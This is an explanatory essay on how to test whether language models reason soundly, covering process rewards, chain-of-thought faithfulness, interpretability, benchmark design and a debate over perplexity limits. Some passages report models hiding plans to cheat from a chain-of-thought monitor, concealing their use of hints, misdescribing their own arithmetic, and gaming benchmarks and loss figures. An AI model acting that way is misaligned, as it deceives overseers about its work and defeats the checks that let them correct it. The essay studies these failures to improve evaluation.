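Developers have good reasons to reward steps as well as answers. Rewarding each correct step gives a model feedback on where it went wrong, and it doesn't reinforce bad steps that happen to end in the right answer. Lightman and colleagues found that feedback on each step worked better than feedback on final answers alone for mathematical problems.

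The grader sees only the text of the steps. Suppose 80% of sound solutions and 20% of unsound ones contain a sentence such as "Let me check this". The sentence is then useful evidence of sound reasoning. If the grader rewards it, training will make it more common whether or not the model checks anything. Once every solution contains the sentence, it no longer helps distinguish sound solutions from unsound ones. The steps have become a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to them as it does to the answers.

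In a 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to stop writing down the plan but often went on cheating, so its chain of thought no longer revealed the cheating.

Developers could try to reward faithfulness itself, but they would need a way to measure it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that existing methods optimise particular measures of faithfulness, and that the gains may not carry over to others. Rewarding only the answers doesn't guarantee honest working either. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a setting where using hints earned rewards, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

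A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't solve the problem without it. Emmons and colleagues found that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when the task forced them to reason in writing. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer when the problem is hard than when the model could have answered immediately. Even on a hard problem, though, the model could still leave out why it chose one approach over another.

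### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a system's internal processing directly. Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, argues that AI companies rely too much on high scores in behavioural tests, and that showing a system is intelligent requires uncovering the mechanisms behind its behaviour. The main advantage of inspection is that it could distinguish systems that give identical answers for different reasons, as Block's machine and Aunt Bertha do for an hour.

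*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal components estimated the total, while another computed its last digit, 5. Combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described a correct method that it hadn't used, the one taught in schools, in which one adds 6 and 9, carries the one, and then adds the tens.

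No set of test answers would have revealed this, and the model's own account was misleading. Inspection also suggests that the model hadn't only memorised the sum, because it was combining two partial results. This doesn't establish whether the method is sound. The method differs from what people learn at school, but that isn't a fault if it works for other numbers. Finding out whether it does requires testing more sums or analysing the mechanism much more fully.

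This evidence is still limited. Lindsey and colleagues traced the processing in a simplified copy of the model, which can differ from the original, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also used short prompts, whereas a model may write thousands of words on a hard problem. Outsiders usually can't inspect the processing in leading commercial models because the developers keep the weights secret.

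Researchers can also easily find information inside a model that the model doesn't use, so they need to change the information and see whether the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model had worked out the state first and then its capital, at least for that question. But a person still had to decide what the model's components represented, so internal inspection still requires a judge who can reason.

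### Why a conference wants its authors on video

Nobody can inspect a person's reasoning in this way, so examiners often ask people to explain their work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will require this of everyone who submits a paper for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important problems without the authors understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worry about talks by people who can't answer basic questions about their own results, and about the number of submissions. The two previous conferences each received about 800, while the public list of *STOC 2027 Submissions* contains 1,665, even with a new limit of five per author.

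Each STOC submission needs a video of about 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but an author has to give the talk. The video can't correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof, and reviewers still judge mainly the paper.

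It makes sense to judge separately whether a proof is correct and whether its authors understand it. When a difficult proof took its authors months to find, its correctness was good evidence that they understood it. Now a proof can be correct while its authors understand very little of it, so the conference has to test their understanding in another way.

A video is fairly weak evidence of that understanding, because the author can rehearse it and nobody can interrupt. The author could even learn a script that an AI system wrote, much as a school can prepare its pupils for an inspector's usual questions. A live interview would be harder to fake, since the examiner could ask what happens without one of the assumptions and then follow up on the answer. But holding interviews for 1,665 papers would take reviewers a great deal of time.

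The video can also cause false fails. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Some researchers understand their work well but explain it badly, perhaps because they are nervous or speaking a foreign language. The rule makes more sense for a conference, which needs good speakers, than for a journal that only publishes papers.

Even a clear and honest explanation may not describe how the author reached the result. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they had chosen on quality, and almost all denied that position could have mattered. A mathematician who explains a proof well probably understands it, but may have found it by a lucky guess or by asking a language model.

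## How should evaluations of language models be designed?

No test of reasoning can rule out every unsound process, but many benchmarks have avoidable faults. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences and found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed how these benchmarks worked.

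About 78% of the papers defined the quality they meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 17% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions at random, and more than a quarter relied at least partly on whatever data was easiest to get. Relying on convenient data can distort the results. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on old AIME questions therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers used margins of error or statistical tests to compare models, and only about half gave any evidence of construct validity.

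These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, the two experts agreed only moderately (about 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
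|---|---|
| Define the quality | Names mathematical reasoning, but doesn't separate reading skill from logic |
| Measure nothing else | Also tests calculation, with no calculator built in |
| Choose representative tasks | Has varied problems that people checked, but no reworded versions |
| Report the limits of reused data | Uses only new problems |
| Prepare for contamination | Holds back no secret problems |
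| Compare models statistically | Has a large sample and reports variation between runs |
| Analyse the errors | Has no error analysis |
| Justify the test | Explains how it improves on earlier problem sets, but not how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general |

They still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths. The gaps matter more to someone who treats a high score as evidence of logical reasoning.

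Some recommendations conflict, so a designer can't always follow all of them fully. For example, publishing all the questions lets outsiders check them for errors, but it also lets developers train on them.

### Secret questions

A model can't memorise questions that nobody outside the testing team has seen. The team can keep the whole test private, or publish a sample and hold back the rest.

For public questions, Bean and colleagues recommend a canary string, a long random code that the tester puts in every file of the test. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any file that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on the test. But someone who copies a question onto a web forum probably won't copy the code too, and the code doesn't stop a developer who never searches for it from training on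 the test.

Secrecy makes faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI discovered the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its problems and tests, and a private benchmark with just as many faults might stay in use for years. The tester can reduce this risk by letting a few independent reviewers read everything. Keeping the questions secret is also hard because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's computers. The developer then has the questions, though not the answers, so the tester needs either a binding agreement that the developer won't keep the questions or a new set for the next test.

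Scores can also reveal the answers. Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and scores any number of answer sheets. A developer who has never seen the questions fills in 401 sheets by tossing a coin. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all the sheets. This final sheet will get about 69% of the questions right.

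A developer who builds many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score is using the same kind of information. The tester can limit the number of attempts or round the published scores. Developers also need at least one test that they never use for training or for choosing between versions, although they may then miss an improvement the test could have helped them find.

### Fresh questions

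Another way to prevent memorisation is to write new questions after the model has finished training. This is expensive if people write them, as they did for GSM1k. A program can produce questions much more cheaply, but they may all be variations on a few templates.

New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a rise in the best score from 70% in spring to 75% in autumn may not mean that models have improved. To check, the tester can give both sets of questions to a model that hasn't changed and wasn't trained on either. If it scores 60% on the spring set and 64% on the autumn set, easier questions probably explain most of the rise in the best score.

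In a dynamic benchmark, people look for questions that the current model gets wrong, developers train a new model on them, and the process repeats. *Dynabench* (2021) presented this as a way to keep benchmarks useful as models improve. But Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, prove that models can stop improving after only three rounds. They also describe a design that guarantees further progress but is much more complicated to run.

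The theorem shows that progress can stall this early, but not that it usually does. In the experiment in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), workers wrote 550 new items in each round, and the researchers stopped after 20 rounds because performance was levelling off. The model became harder to fool as the researchers updated it, so each round probably yielded fewer useful questions for the same effort.

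Questions chosen because one model gets them wrong also give a misleading score. Suppose two models each get 90% of all questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If testers keep only the questions that the first model gets wrong, it will score 0% and the second about 90%. Such questions help testers find weaknesses, but they need a random sample of questions to find out how common those weaknesses are.

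### Equal preparation

Giving every model the same practice before a test can remove an unfair advantage. In the experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, this kind of extra training made benchmark rankings much more consistent. Testers can rarely retrain commercial models, but they can give them all the same worked examples, tools, time and number of attempts.

Equal preparation also includes making sure every model can answer in the required form. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed called for structured output, such as a particular file format, which can be difficult in itself. They suggest testing that skill separately and allowing retries, so that a model that reasons well but omits a bracket can correct the mistake.

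Giving models practice questions before a test takes extra computing and makes the test less realistic, since most customers won't prepare a model this way. If the practice questions are too similar to the test questions, every model may also learn the same shortcut and score too high. Reporting scores with and without practice lets customers choose the more relevant figure.

### Several measures of one quality

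If two tests measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other. Scores on these tests should agree less closely with scores on tests of unrelated abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls these two requirements convergent and discriminant validity, and traces them to Cronbach and Meehl.

Agreement between tests can be misleading if they have the same fault. Suppose reasoning skill accounts for half the variance in each of two tests' scores, familiarity with multiple-choice questions for 30%, and unrelated errors for the rest. The scores will correlate at 0.8. If the second test used written answers instead, and skill at writing them was unrelated to skill at multiple choice, the correlation would fall to 0.5. The lower figure gives a better idea of how much the scores depend on reasoning.

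Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended in 1959 that psychologists measure each trait by several methods. For language models, these could include multiple-choice questions, written explanations and practical tasks. Each method needs its own questions and marking, so testers have to choose between using more methods and asking more questions with each.

If an evaluation averages several measures, developers who want a higher average will probably work on whichever measure is easiest to raise. The tester should therefore report the scores separately and investigate if one rises while the others stay the same.

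### Retiring a worn-out test

As models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, the differences between them become smaller than the margin of error, and a larger share of the remaining failures comes from faulty questions. The tester can decide in advance when to retire the benchmark, for example when scores no longer distinguish the five best models, or when reviewers attribute a quarter of the remaining failures to the test. Without such a rule, a developer could abandon a test because its model was falling behind.

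Retiring a test makes it harder to measure progress over many years, so it helps to run the old and new tests on the same models for a while. When the software company Cognition released a harder version of its coding benchmark in October 2026, its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compared eight models on both versions. Kimi K3 was about 10 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, on the old test and 28 points behind on the new one. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

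Larger gaps between models' scores make the ranking less dependent on luck, but they don't show that the test measures the right thing. A test that required an obscure file format might also produce large gaps.

### A maintainer's judgement

FrontierCode is also meant to test whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, would accept a program. A program can pass the tests in SWE-bench, an earlier coding benchmark, and still be so badly written that the maintainers would turn it down.

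In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the evaluation's tasks and marking criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Software tests, marking schemes and other checks apply these criteria to each solution. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and the others get a graded score for quality. Users can therefore compare the quality of solutions that pass, and a well-written program that doesn't work gets no credit.

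FrontierCode 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness. Suppose a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part. A narrow test would check only the reported bug, but by FrontierCode's standard a good programmer would look for the other one too.

This is closer to how people judge programmers, but it can also fail good work. A programmer who changes only what the user asked for may be showing sensible restraint. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. Cognition attributes this to more careful checking, which often turned up unusual cases the original had missed. The difference may also mean that the benchmark is stricter than maintainers are in everyday work.

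The first version had 150 tasks, so the maintainers must have spent at least 6,000 hours on it, or about three years of full-time work for one person. The benefit is hard to judge from the published figures. Lu and colleagues first report an 81% reduction in false passes compared with SWE-bench Pro, but later in the same announcement they call it an 81% reduction in all marking errors compared with other leading benchmarks. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so an independent check would be valuable.

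### Testing the test

Designers of reasoning tests can include systems that they know reason badly. If one of those systems passes, something is wrong with the test. Similarly, a laboratory that checks drinking water for bacteria can test a sample to which someone has deliberately added bacteria, and a negative result means that something is wrong with the test.

Designers can check a test by running it on systems they know are unsound. Some of these can be very simple, such as a program that always chooses the longest answer. Others can be language models trained to make one specific mistake or to memorise leaked answers. If one of them passes, the designers have found a false pass before anyone relies on the test. They should also include some reasoners they trust, since a test that fails every system would fail all the unsound ones too.

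Catching all the planted systems is weaker evidence than it seems. A test that misses 26% of such systems would still have about a 5% chance of catching ten out of ten. The designers may also think only of faults that their test already detects. A separate team could build the planted systems without telling the designers which faults it chose, but it couldn't plant a fault that nobody has thought of.

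### Designing a test of how models weigh evidence

Suppose a news organisation wants to know whether a model weighs conflicting evidence soundly. The tester first has to define "soundly", since it could mean many things. Here it means that when sources disagree, the model gives a probability close to the one that probability theory supports. The test doesn't cover finding the evidence or deciding what to publish.

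One question might be about a shipment of olive oil. In the past, 20% of shipments contained cheaper oil. A laboratory that is right 90% of the time reports that this one does. A taster who is right 70% of the time thinks it is pure. A trade newsletter also reports that the oil is impure, but its only source is the laboratory.

The initial odds of impurity are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the laboratory and the taster make mistakes independently, the laboratory's report multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the taster's opinion divides them by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The newsletter doesn't change the odds, so the final odds are about 0.96, a probability of 49%. Common reasoning mistakes lead to different answers.

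| Method | Probability that the oil is impure |
|---|---|
| Weigh all the evidence correctly | 49% |
| Take the share of sources that report impurity | 67% |
| Ignore the 20% base rate | 79% |
| Count the newsletter as a second laboratory | 90% |

The test has four sections, on sources of unequal reliability, base rates, copied reports and irrelevant details. Every case has two versions that differ in one respect, such as whether the newsletter appears, and the model sees them in separate conversations. The model passes a case if both answers are within 10 percentage points of the correct ones. This margin is somewhat arbitrary, so the tester should also report how the results change with a margin of 5 or 15 points.

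To choose the cases, the tester lists the relevant subjects, numbers of sources and ways of presenting evidence, then draws combinations at random. Each combination gets only one case, to keep the cases independent. Real sources rarely state how reliable they are, so in half the cases the model has to infer a source's reliability from its record, such as 45 correct results in the last 50. The model may use a calculator, since the test isn't about arithmetic.

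The number of cases depends on how precise the results need to be. If the true success rate in a section is *p*, a 95% margin of error of *m* requires about

1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

cases. For a success rate of 80% and a margin of 5 points, that is 246. With 250 cases in each section, the test has 1,000 cases and an overall margin of about 2.5 points. If each case takes two hours to write and check, the whole test takes about a year of one person's time. It still can't detect rare mistakes, because even 250 right answers out of 250 would only rule out an error rate above about 1.2%.

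Next, the tester runs the test on some programs that should fail it. One always answers 50%, which would get the olive oil case right. The tester can make this program right less often by spreading the correct answers evenly between 5% and 95%. In the first two sections, the tester can also make the correct answers to the two versions differ by more than 20 points, so that no fixed answer gets both right. The program will then score about 11% overall.

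Another program weighs evidence perfectly except that it counts copied reports as new evidence. It scores about 75% overall but close to zero on copied reports. It would pass a test with an overall pass mark of 70%, but it would be dangerous in a newsroom, where many reports repeat the same source. The tester therefore has to set a standard for each section. A third planted system is a model trained on the answers to half the cases. It should do much better on that half, which gives the tester an idea of how a leak would affect the scores.

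Several statisticians also take the test. If they get only 70% of the cases right, the questions are probably unclear or the answer key contains mistakes.

Before testing any real model, the tester writes down what counts as cheating and how to score it. For example, searching for the answer key or reading the marking program counts as cheating, but writing a short program to do the calculation doesn't. The headline score treats cheating as failure, because the news organisation wants honest work. The tester also reports how often the model cheated and what its score would be if those attempts were left out or counted as successes. If the scores differ by more than 5 points, the tester gives no headline score. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how it counted cheating.

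Suppose a model then scores 91% on unequal reliability, 84% on base rates, 58% on copied reports and 88% on irrelevant details. A good summary would say that the model was usually close to the correct probability on new cases of these kinds, but often went wrong when one source had copied another (58%, give or take 6 points). The news organisation would then know that someone else should trace each report to its source. Reporting only the 80% average, or concluding that "the model weighs evidence soundly", would hide this weakness.

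### Should perplexity set a limit on AI?

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over a test with much higher stakes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Each company would promise not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

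Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. The pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

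OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This faster decline makes the question of limits more urgent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He publishes Anthropic's loss figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

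| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

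The two companies' positions are closer than this may suggest. Pachocki had already named advances outside pretraining as a problem, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a clear link to practical tests, and uncertainty about how low perplexity can go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses all four. Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss and add a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

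The rule about defining the quality first supports Kaplan. Perplexity has an exact definition, but the limit is meant to control how dangerous a model is, which depends only partly on how well the model predicts text.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much a limit on perplexity alone would miss. Ivanov studied 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress (the 95% interval is 35% to 75% of the current pace). Ivanov isn't sure that it would be, particularly if a limit led companies to put all their effort into other methods. Even so, a policy that halved the pace could be worth having.

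Companies' measurements would be easier to compare if they all used the same new test material. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample is small, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create one set of text for every company to use. Ivanov tested models on text from after their training and found that perplexities on code, web pages and other material agreed closely. This partly answers the worry that OpenAI's figures improved only because its newer models had trained on more code.

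It would be harder to stop companies from gaming the test. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful guide to progress even though companies have tried for years to minimise it, while many benchmarks have stopped being useful. But a company facing a limit would benefit from a higher loss, so the past record, from when less depended on the figure, is limited evidence that loss would stay reliable.

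Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could use a subtler one, reserving a little probability for nonsense at every step. If the published figures are natural logarithms per token, reserving 2.7% would erase GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o, and the company could easily reverse the change later.

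The rule about cheating would require companies to agree in advance which changes to their training and measurement count as gaming. Larsen and colleagues warn that this could be unclear even to an honest auditor. They suggest that auditors inspect the training data and methods, and give a suspicious model extra training to bring out hidden abilities, which is a form of equal preparation. Before relying on the auditors, someone could test them by building capable models with artificially high perplexity and seeing how many the auditors catch.

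Larsen and colleagues favour a limit despite these problems, because companies could improve an imperfect standard over time. They would prefer a limit that also stopped companies from saving up better training methods, which could make progress jump when the limit ended. The companies would also need a rule for replacing the measure if it stopped tracking what models can do.

The wording of the result matters a lot. Kaplan writes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A very low loss is therefore a good reason to expect a capable model, but a company can't infer that its model is weak because it kept within the limit, as o3 shows.
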